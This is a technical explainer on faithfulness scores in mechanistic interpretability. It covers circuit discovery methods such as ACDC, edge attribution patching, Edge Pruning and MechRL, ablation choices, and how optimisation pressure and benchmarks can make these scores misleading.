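# Optimisation pressure on faithfulness scores in automated searches for model explanations

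## Circuits, ablations and the faithfulness score

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes between input and output. Researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying a small part of the network, called a circuit, that they claim produces it. They test the claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the network still performs, then summarise the result as a faithfulness score. In the early studies, people found circuits by hand and used the score as a final check. Search programs and AI agents now use it to choose among thousands of candidate circuits, keeping those that score highest.

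### A transformer as a graph

The networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a number, its logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. The layers between input and output have two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another, for instance from an earlier name to the end of the sentence. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later component reads from.

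Because the total is a sum, one can split any component's input into the contributions of all the earlier components. Each contribution is an edge of the graph, running from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives its edge count as 32,491. Each head has three separate inputs (query and key, which determine the positions it reads from, and value, which determines what it copies), and each input receives an edge from everything upstream. The total consists of 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output.

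A circuit is a subset of these components and edges, proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, a search program that kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges for the task of predicting a year later than a given one. Those edges have 2^32,491 possible subsets, so every search tests only a tiny fraction of the possible circuits.

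### The indirect object task

Most of the definitions below are easiest to see on one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, took apart in GPT-2 small. The prompt is:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right next word is "Mary". The model ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain this behaviour. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies the remaining name to the output. This sequence of steps is their claim about the mechanism, meaning the computation the intact model uses.

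Testing the claim takes a contrast prompt, which resembles the original but has a different right answer:

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

One word has changed, and the answer is now "John". Researchers also call this kind of prompt corrupted or counterfactual, and some use a third name so that neither answer is right. The features that the two prompts share, such as the grammar and the shop, don't help in choosing between the names.

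### Switching off the rest of the model

Ablation means replacing an internal signal during a run of the model so that the signal no longer carries its usual information. Three kinds are common.

Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. That value is arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, perhaps because later components rely on a signal's average level.

Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name occurs twice and keeps the grammar.

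Resample ablation replaces the signal with the value it takes on another prompt, such as the contrast prompt, so the next component still receives a value that the model actually produces.

With resample ablation a test of a circuit runs as follows. The researcher runs the model on the contrast prompt and stores every component's output. Then the model reads the original prompt, and each component receives, for every incoming edge, either the live signal (if the edge belongs to the circuit) or the stored one (if it does not). Hanna and colleagues write the input to a component v as

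input to v = sum over edges from u to v of [ i × z(u) + (1 − i) × z′(u) ]

where i is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the others, z(u) is the live output of component u and z′(u) the stored one. With every edge in the circuit this is an ordinary run on the original prompt, and with none it is a run on the contrast prompt. In between, the live outputs are not those of a normal run. A component inside the circuit computes from inputs that are partly replaced, and it passes the consequences on.

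### Two scores

The older score looks only at the two names. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the score is the share of it that survives:

percentage recovered = 100 × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model)

Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for the full model. Their circuit fell short of that by 0.46, so it reached 3.10, or 87% of the full model's average. The score can exceed 100%, because GPT-2 small contains heads that push against the right name, and a circuit that leaves them out can favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Whether a score above 100% is good depends on the aim. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that researchers use "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help performance and for finding every part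 with an effect, helpful or not. For the second aim, 120% is as bad as 80%, so Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, score circuits by their distance from 1 in either direction.

Many papers also subtract a baseline, the logit difference with everything ablated, from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that a negative score then means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Without the baseline, a negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name.

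The second score compares the whole list of next-word probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next word one takes the model's probability p and the circuit's probability q, computes p × ln(p/q), and adds up the results. The sum is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they part. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, normalises it as

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. A perfect match gives 1 and the empty circuit gives 0.

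Suppose a model knows only two next words. On the original prompt it gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. A circuit gives them 80% and 20%, and cutting every edge gives 10% and 90%, the same as the contrast prompt. Then KL is 0.037, KL_cut is 1.758, and f is 0.98. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, so the same circuit recovers ln 4 / ln 9 of the original difference, which is 63%, or 82% with the baseline subtracted. These three scores for the same circuit and prompts would leave quite different impressions in an abstract, so a threshold such as "at least 0.9" means little until one knows the formula.

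On real models, the KL score and the logit difference also measure different things. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49% on IOI, so about half of the probability lies on other words. The KL score depends on that half too, while the logit difference doesn't. The ablation matters at least as much as the formula, since Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the score of one fixed circuit can vary widely with the replacement values.

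### Completeness and minimality

The full model gets a perfect score on every formula, so a score is informative only when reported with the circuit's size. On IOI, Khadka reports f = 0.90 for a circuit of 211 edges and 0.96 for one of 1,123, found by two different search methods. The score alone cannot determine which circuit is the better explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore use two further criteria alongside faithfulness.

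A circuit is complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. This test reverses the earlier one by ablating the circuit, keeping everything else, and checking whether the model can still pick "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures completeness as the accuracy of what remains, which should be close to zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the earlier test as one of sufficiency and this one as a test of necessity.

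Completeness matters because models contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. In the extreme case, a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough, so each is perfectly faithful alone but is only half of the explanation. *Interpretability in the Wild* sets a stricter criterion than simple removal: for every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing it from the whole model should leave nearly the same logit difference. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers chose K at random or by type of head. When they searched for the worst K, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's whole logit difference, so the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete by the paper's strictest test.

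A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components. Wang and colleagues checked this by requiring that removing each head change the result in at least one situation, possibly with other heads already removed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván built a toy case in which this check fails. One component always outputs +1 and another always outputs −1, so removing either one makes the answer wrong, but removing both changes nothing. Every test that removes one component at a time will therefore keep both, although the circuit doesn't need them.

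### What the score stands in for

Researchers want to know whether a circuit is the mechanism behind the model's answer. They can't observe this directly, so they use the match in output under ablation as a proxy. A good match shows that, on the prompts and with the ablation tested, the circuit's edges carry enough information to reproduce the answer. Hanna and colleagues argue that this justifies studying the circuit in place of the full model, since conclusions drawn from an unfaithful circuit could be misleading.

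But different computations can give the same answers. If every test prompt named the recipient first, as the Mary-and-John prompt does, "copy the first name" and "copy the name that occurs only once" would always agree. Comparing outputs on those prompts could not distinguish a circuit that does one from a model that does the other. The IOI prompts use both orders of names, which rules out this confusion but not ones that nobody has thought of.

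Wang and colleagues built a naïve circuit that left out the spare heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their more thorough circuit differed from the model by 0.46. Only the knockout tests showed that the naïve circuit was less complete.

Ablation also changes the conditions under which a circuit is judged, because the circuit's components receive partly replaced inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this change context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. A circuit may score well because it handles the replaced inputs well, which is not part of the model's normal work. The faithfulness score can then misrank circuits, giving the higher score to the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well on unseen prompts. Geng and colleagues found misrankings among circuits of equal size that they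 had made by editing published ones. No search was involved, so the misrankings come from the score itself and a better search would not remove them.

### Optimisation pressure

An imperfect score can still be useful if people consult it occasionally, but it becomes less safe to use as more depends on it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure selects for a high score, through the number of candidates it compares or the optimisation steps it takes. In Khadka's comparison, ACDC ran GPT-2 small 11,918 times to find one IOI circuit, and training a learned search policy on twelve tasks took about 600,000 runs.

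The general worry goes by the name of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal and the measure as two quantities that differ by a discrepancy, and models optimisation as looking only at cases where the measure is above some high threshold. For circuits it helps to split the discrepancy in two:

score = quality as an explanation + chance error + systematic error

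The chance error in a faithfulness score depends on which prompts are in the test set. A search that keeps the best of many candidates tends to keep one whose error happened to raise its score, so the score overstates the candidate's quality and usually falls on fresh prompts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a broader version of this effect as regressional Goodhart. Whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with a goal, options selected for scoring well on the measure can be expected to do somewhat worse on the goal than their scores suggest.

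Using more prompts does not reduce systematic error. If a circuit scores well because it suits the replacement signals, testing it on ten times as many prompts will only confirm the high score more precisely. A strong search can go straight to such circuits, which a weak search might never find. *Embedded Agency* also describes this kind of problem, calling it extremal Goodhart: optimisation moves outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. How well a score works under light selection is then a poor guide to how well it will work under heavy selection.

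According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of optimisation pressure depends on which has more extreme values, the goal or the discrepancy between the goal and the score. If excellent candidates are more common than wildly overrated ones, selecting harder keeps improving the result. In the opposite case, it first stops helping and can then make the result worse. Which case applies to a given circuit search has to be tested, and the test requires a way to tell a right circuit from a wrong one without using the score.

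### Models whose mechanism is known

One way to test a circuit search is to run it on a model built to have a known circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program might sort a list, or compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Because the weights carry out the program exactly, a researcher can compare the circuit the search returns with the compiled one, edge by edge.

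Tracr models, however, differ from trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each quantity has its own reserved space, whereas trained networks are thought to pack many quantities into the same space. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to implement a prescribed circuit. The training program swaps internal signals between two inputs, in both the transformer and the prescribed circuit, and penalises the transformer when its output differs from the circuit's. It also swaps signals in the transformer's components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and one is a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

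These models are small and do one task each, so a search that succeeds on them may still fail on GPT-2. Using them also requires some judgement calls. InterpBench specifies its circuits by component, so Geng and colleagues had to convert them before they could score edges. Even when the program is fully known, as it is for the Tracr model that tracks the letter x, the choice of ablation can matter. One edge in that model carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so zero ablation destroys the information while resample ablation leaves it intact. Miller and colleagues concluded that the edge belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but can be left out under resample ablation.

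## What each automated search maximises

Automated circuit searches differ in how heavily they rely on the faithfulness score. Attribution methods rank edges by an estimate of their effect and measure the score only on finished circuits. ACDC measures the score for every edge it tests. Learned-mask methods follow the score's gradient for thousands of steps, and MechRL, which Khadka published in May 2026, learns from about 600,000 measurements of it. ACDC finds smaller circuits than MechRL on most behaviours, so more optimisation pressure does not always produce a smaller circuit.

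### Ranking edges by estimated effect

The exact way to find out whether an edge matters is to ablate it and see how the output changes. For GPT-2 small that takes 32,491 runs of the model, one per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these changes at once. Hanna and colleagues write the estimate for an edge from component u to component v as

EAP score = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (gradient of L at the input of v)

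where z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u on the original and the contrast prompt, and L is a loss, usually the logit difference with its sign reversed. The gradient gives the change in the loss per unit of change in v's input. Suppose the edge carries a single number, 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrast prompt, and the gradient is −0.2. The score is (1 − 3) × (−0.2) = 0.4, so ablating the edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.4. Two forward runs and one backward run give a score for every edge, and the simplest version of the method then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

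The estimate treats the loss as a straight line. Where the loss happens to be flat at the original prompt, the gradient is zero and so is the score, even if swapping the signal would change the answer. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

EAP-IG score = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) × (sum of the gradients at m blends)

The blends mix the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens, in steps from contrast to original. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. Their variant also works with the KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP cannot use this loss because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is ablated, so every gradient is zero.

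Hanna and colleagues chose edges with a greedy search over attribution scores, then tested the resulting circuits for faithfulness. They built circuits of 17 sizes between 30 and 1,000 edges, going up to 2,000 if none was faithful, and looked for small ones that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They used the greedy search because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the k highest-scoring edges. They ranked edges by absolute score. Ranking by signed score would have produced circuits that do the task better but lack the components that work against the right answer.

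Both variants estimate each edge's effect with the rest of the model intact, so two heads that back each other up can both get low scores and drop out of the circuit. The method also works better on some behaviours than on others. In Khadka's comparison, EAP-IG needed 100 edges to reach f = 0.9 when predicting a later year, but 1,000 for IOI. On a simple syllogism, it still fell just short of 0.9 with 3,000 edges.

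### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output.

1. Take a component and one of its incoming edges.
2. Replace that edge's signal with its value on the contrast prompt, leaving earlier removals in place.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's next-word probabilities and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
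5. Go on to the next edge, then to the next component.

Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, the edges into it can no longer affect the output, so they need no test. Khadka's ACDC searches took between 3,401 and 19,940 model runs per behaviour. Khadka tried three thresholds for each behaviour and kept the smallest circuit with f of at least 0.9. Faster versions of ACDC make it practical to try more settings. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cut ACDC's running time by up to 80% by keeping high numerical precision only for the attention head under test.

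The threshold limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but not the total. Conmy and colleagues used τ = 0.0575 for their main IOI circuit, so a hundred removals that each add 0.05 would all pass and together add 5. A removal that lowers the divergence also passes, whatever the edge does in the intact model. Suppose earlier cuts have weakened the heads that favour "Mary". Cutting a head that pushes against "Mary" then brings the output back towards the intact model's, so ACDC drops it, and the two errors cancel. Conmy and colleagues did have trouble finding the heads that push against the correct name. These appeared only at very low thresholds, for example in a circuit of 443 edges at τ = 0.00398, which also contained many heads absent from the manual circuit.

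When Conmy and colleagues set their searches to maximise the logit difference instead of using KL divergence, some IOI circuits reached values above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. These circuits do the task far more strongly than the model they are supposed to explain. Agreement with the manual circuits also fell, as measured by the area under a curve (AUC). This is roughly the chance that an edge from the manual circuit ranks above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. ACDC's AUC dropped from 0.87 to 0.59 on IOI and from 0.85 to 0.46 on the later-year task, but barely changed on a third task, completing Python documentation. The manual circuits are imperfect references, but a logit difference of 15 is clearly wrong even without comparing the circuits to them.

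Conmy and colleagues found that matching the model's logit difference, rather than maximising it, was unstable. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, and whether ACDC kept an edge depended on whether the circuit's logit difference was above or below the model's when the edge was tested.

### Training a mask

Mask methods adjust the whole circuit at once. They give every component or edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the live signal passes on and how much comes from the contrast prompt. Gradient descent then changes the masks, leaving the model's own weights alone, to lower a loss of the form

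loss = KL divergence from the full model + λ × (size of the mask)

Without the second term the best mask would be all ones, which is the full model.

Subnetwork probing originally searched for a subnetwork from which a simple classifier could read linguistic information. To find circuits with it, Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier, made the KL divergence the objective and replaced zero ablation with contrast prompts. The method has one mask per component, so every edge between two surviving components stays in the circuit. They trained it with 32 values of λ, from 0.01 to 250, to get circuits of different sizes.

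Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave every edge its own mask, plus one for each component that can switch off all its outgoing edges together. Their loss is

L = KL + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target share. While gradient descent lowers L by changing the masks, the program raises λ₁ and λ₂ for as long as s lags behind t, so the penalty grows until enough edges go. The target itself climbs over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend ending above 1, a target that no circuit can reach, because the pressure to remove edges then never lets up.

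A finished circuit needs masks of exactly 0 or 1, and a switch gives gradient descent nothing to work with: a small nudge has no effect until the switch flips. The solution, called a relaxation, is to replace the switch with a random number whose distribution can shift smoothly. At each step the program draws u between 0 and 1 for every mask and computes

x = sigmoid( (2/3) × ln(u / (1 − u)) + a )

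mask = 1.2x − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts a. Because of the stretching and cutting off, many draws land exactly on 0 or 1. At a = 3, 71% of draws are exactly 1, and at a = −3, 71% are exactly 0. At a = 0, about 95% lie in between, and only those draws carry the gradient. After the last step, the program rounds every mask. A mask between 0 and 1 gives a component a mixture that neither prompt produces, so rounding may lose some of the fit. Bhaskar and colleagues score the rounded circuit, so this flaw lowers Edge Pruning's score rather than raising it.

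A GPT-2 small run takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompt pairs each, about 45 minutes on one GPU. With 96.6% of edges removed, and 200 IOI prompts to search on, the results were:

| Method | KL divergence | Search time in seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 |

Edge Pruning scores best on the quantity it directly minimises. The test used different prompts from the search, so memorising prompts does not explain the lead. But the search and the test used contrast prompts made the same way, so a circuit that merely suits that kind of replacement would keep its advantage. The method also works on large models. In CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 3.88 million edges, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79% of logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

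Bhaskar and colleagues also noticed a loophole in one of the standard task scores. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17", the score adds up the probability of all later years and subtracts that of all earlier ones, so a circuit that always predicted 99 would score very well. They added a second score that counts only the ten years on either side of the start date, so always predicting 99 gains nothing for most dates.

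DiscoGP, a mask method from 2025, adds a third term to the loss. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give its objective as

L = fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ꜀ × completeness

Fidelity measures how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour, and sparsity is the average probability-like value of the edge masks. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task. DiscoGP also adds random noise to its masks, but it rounds them to 0 or 1 before running the model and ignores the rounding when it computes gradients (a straight-through estimator). Each edge is therefore either fully kept or fully removed when the model runs, but the gradients are approximate.

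DiscoGP uses zero ablation, so its circuits have to work without any signal from the other edges. Using an extension of the method, Chen and colleagues found an IOI circuit of 1,158 edges that gave the right name every time. The remaining 31,000 or so edges produced it 46% of the time, close to the rate for guessing between two names. None of the other searches in this section tests how well the remaining edges do the task during the search.

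### Rewarding a policy

MechRL uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program (the policy) to choose actions that earn a high total reward. At each step, Khadka's policy receives a description of the remaining graph and its current faithfulness. It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. Cuts are permanent, and an episode lasts at most 150 actions.

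The full graph has too many edges for the policy to choose from, so EAP-IG first selects K = 3,000 candidate edges for each behaviour. The policy can't recover an edge that this prefilter has discarded. For induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the prefilter had to keep about 16,000 edges before a faithful circuit was possible, and Khadka left that behaviour out.

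The reward comes from a potential, a single number for the quality of the current circuit:

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of edges left and f is the KL-based faithfulness score. The first term is the share of candidate edges removed, times a weight w. The second term applies a penalty λ only to the shortfall of f below a target τ, so exceeding the target adds no reward. Khadka sets w = 1, λ = 5 and τ equal to the faithfulness of the full candidate set. The reward for a step is the change in Φ.

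With a target of 0.95, a circuit of 1,000 edges and f = 0.95 has a potential of 1 − 1,000/3,000 = 0.667. If the policy then cuts 30 edges, the first term rises by 30/3,000 = 0.01. The reward is +0.01 if f stays at 0.95. If f falls to 0.94, the penalty is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 and the reward is −0.04.

At these settings, the reward for removing 150 edges offsets the penalty for losing 0.01 of faithfulness. Khadka describes the faithfulness target as a near-hard constraint, but the policy can still gain reward by missing it if it removes enough edges. Apart from a mild discount on later steps, an episode's rewards add up to the final circuit's potential. On the simple syllogism, with a target of 0.93, the policy's first circuit had 1,175 edges and f = 0.826, for a potential of 0.09. Further training on that task produced a circuit with 290 edges and f = 0.92, for a potential of 0.85.

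Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of IOI, the later-year task and Python documentation. Each behaviour has twenty pairs of original and contrast prompts. Training ran for 1,200 rounds of 512 steps, or about 51,000 measurements per behaviour on the same twenty pairs. To produce a circuit, Khadka runs the trained policy sixteen times (sixteen rollouts) and keeps the most faithful result. This selection uses f again, so it can again favour circuits that fit the twenty pairs by chance.

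Khadka then applied the frozen policy to seven new behaviours. It did best on choosing a pronoun to match a name, with f = 0.997 and 628 edges. On recalling the capital of a country, it reached 0.843 with 753 edges. After 80 more rounds of training on each behaviour separately, f ranged from 0.89 to 0.995 and the circuits had 290 to 700 edges. Khadka says the frozen policy's results need no search per behaviour. This slightly overstates the saving, because EAP-IG still selects 3,000 edges for each new task and the best-of-sixteen choice takes about 2,500 model runs.

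Circuit size is better evidence of transfer than f. Policies that started from scratch also reached the faithfulness target within a few tens of rounds, because the prefilter had already supplied a faithful set of edges. But even after 200 rounds, their circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the pretrained policy's circuits after 80 rounds, so the pretrained policy seems to have learned something general about pruning.

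ACDC nevertheless found smaller circuits than the policy on nine of the ten behaviours in the comparison. For the pronoun task, ACDC's circuit had 67 edges and the policy's had 390. The targets may explain part of that gap, because ACDC's circuit only had to reach 0.9, while the policy's reward set the target at 1.00. Khadka also checked the circuits against random ones and published components, but the reward does not include any of those checks.

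### Pressure from a shared benchmark

Benchmarks extend the selection from circuits to whole methods. MIB, from Mueller and colleagues, asks each method for circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and measures f by the logit difference with the fully ablated baseline subtracted. It then computes two numbers:

CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under the curve of f against circuit size

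CMD (circuit-model distance) = area between that curve and the line f = 1

Higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. The two metrics differ in how they score circuits that outperform the model. At f = 1.5, a circuit favours the right answer 1.5 times as strongly as the model does. Its CPR score is better than that of a perfect match, but its CMD error is 0.5, the same as at f = 0.5. CPR therefore suits a search for helpful parts, and CMD suits a search for the model's mechanism.

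A single row of results can hide this difference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for EAP-IG on IOI in Google's Gemma-2 model. If f averages 3.20, its distance from 1 must average at least 2.20, so the two numbers cannot come from the same circuits. One set of circuits was probably built by ranking edges by signed score and the other by absolute score.

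*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the answer, because these have large absolute scores and so enter the circuit early and lower f. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may include such a component but not yet the ones it normally counteracts.

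For anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study, a larger problem is that both areas depend mostly on large circuits. With MIB's sizes and its way of computing the area, circuits with half of the model's edges account for 40% of the weight, while all sizes up to 2% together account for 3.4%. A method could recover nothing up to 2%, match the model perfectly from 5% upwards, and get a CMD of 0.034. The best methods' CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, where 2% is about 650 edges, is 0.02 to 0.03, so a method could score close to the best even if its small circuits were useless.

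Even so, researchers now use these numbers to decide which methods are better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, validates the attribution method RelP by its CMD on Llama 3.1. In the 2025 shared task, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team tried four ways of merging the scores of several attribution methods and kept the one that worked best. Mueller and colleagues warn that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions".

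MIB guards against part of this with a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects absent from the public data. This should expose a method that has fitted the public prompts by chance, but not one that suits the benchmark's ablation, because both sets use the same kind of contrast prompt. Matching the ablation has a large effect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it computes its scores with contrast prompts and 0.29 with mean ablation.

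A method trained on faithfulness can score higher than a supposed upper bound. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learned to translate component scores from a small Llama model into a mask for a larger one, using a KL loss with a sparsity penalty. On addition, their best version reached a CPR of 0.51, compared with 0.26 for attribution on the larger model itself, which they label an upper bound. They suggest that small models may give a cleaner signal, but one would also expect any method trained on faithfulness to outscore one that was not.

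The table below lists each method's objective and an error that the objective does not penalise. None of the objectives penalises a circuit for depending on the particular replacement values used in the search.

| Method | Objective | Ablation during search | Error left unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimated effect of each edge on the logit difference | Contrast prompt, estimated from gradients | Missing edges where the gradient is flat or another edge serves as backup |
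| EAP-IG | The same, or the effect on KL, averaged over five blends | Contrast prompt, estimated from gradients | Missing edges that back each other up |
| ACDC | Rise in KL below τ for each removed edge | Contrast prompt; zero in some tests | Errors that cancel, and small losses that add up |
| Subnetwork probing, as adapted for circuits | KL plus a penalty on the number of components | Contrast prompt; zero in the original | Unneeded edges between components that stay |
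| Edge Pruning | KL plus a penalty for missing the target share of removed edges | Contrast prompt; zero for Tracr models | Leaving out backup components |
| DiscoGP | Fidelity, sparsity and completeness | Zero | Keeping edges only to make up for missing average signals |
| MechRL | Share of candidate edges removed, minus five times any shortfall in f | Contrast prompt | Chance fit to twenty prompt pairs, and leaving out backup components |

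## Choosing replacement values and contrast prompts

All the searches described so far fix one way of replacing signals before they begin. This choice partly defines the task. To complete an IOI prompt, GPT-2 small has to determine both that a name comes next and which name it is. If the replacement signals come from another sentence that stops just before a name, they already contain the information that a name comes next, so a circuit can score well by supplying only which name it is. If the replacement is zero, the circuit has to supply both. However good the optimiser is, a search that maximises the score will find the circuit for whichever task the ablation sets.

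### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues listed six choices that a researcher makes, knowingly or not, when testing a circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. The table gives the settings for the final test in Wang and colleagues' manual IOI study and for ACDC.

| Choice | Some options | Manual IOI study | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
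| Granularity (the units of the graph) | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type (what the test ablates) | A node (a component's whole output), an edge, or a branch (a full path from input to output) | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, resample | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit names | Specific | All |
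| Direction | Destroy the original signal, or restore it in a contrast run | Destroy | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The two columns differ in four rows, so when Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC by its overlap with the manual circuit, some of the disagreement may have come from the settings. Miller and colleagues warn against this grading when the reference circuit was found using a different ablation.

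The test measures different things depending on which prompt the run starts from and which components are replaced. In an ordinary run, ablating everything outside the circuit tests faithfulness, and ablating the circuit tests completeness. A researcher can also start from the contrast prompt and put the original signals back into the circuit, which should restore the behaviour. This is a looser test than ablating everything outside the circuit, because the restored signals also reach components outside it, which can then help produce the answer.

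### The IOI circuit under other settings

The published score of 87% for the IOI circuit comes from one combination of settings, in which nodes are mean-ablated and the circuit's heads are kept only at the token positions it specifies. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit under different settings.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When edges were ablated at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%. The researchers found this worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this setting best matches their hypothesis. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

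Smaller details also affected the score. Wang and colleagues had computed their averages from about seven prompts per sentence template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. It was also higher when the first name in the sentence was the wrong answer rather than the right one.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4.5 and 1.5. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3 / 3.25, or 92%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. On real prompts the second method also gave much higher scores, which reached tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts where the model barely prefers either name. Even without those outliers, scores for the middle half of the prompts covered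 a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, so its errors partly cancel.

Such effects can raise or lower a score, and it is hard to predict which. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two tests of circuits for copying a sequence. The strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected. The loose test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, and it inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Node ablation on IOI is also loose, because it keeps all the connections among the chosen heads, but it lowered the score, probably because the extra edges can carry signals for or against the right answer.

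### When the correct circuit changes

These choices matter mainly because they can change which circuit is best, not just its score. Miller and colleagues found such a change for the Tracr model that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x.

For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5. The first MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. An attention head in the second layer then averages these marks over the current token and all earlier ones. The head needs the order of the tokens to do this, and it gets that order through a direct edge from the input.

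With z, w, w, y, x as the contrast prompt, resample ablation of the edge from the MLP layer to the head swaps in the marks 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The output becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, which is the contrast prompt's answer, so this edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation of the position edge changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts. Zero ablation of the same edge removes the position information. If the head then averaged over all five tokens at every position, it would output 2/5 at each one, which is correct only at the last.

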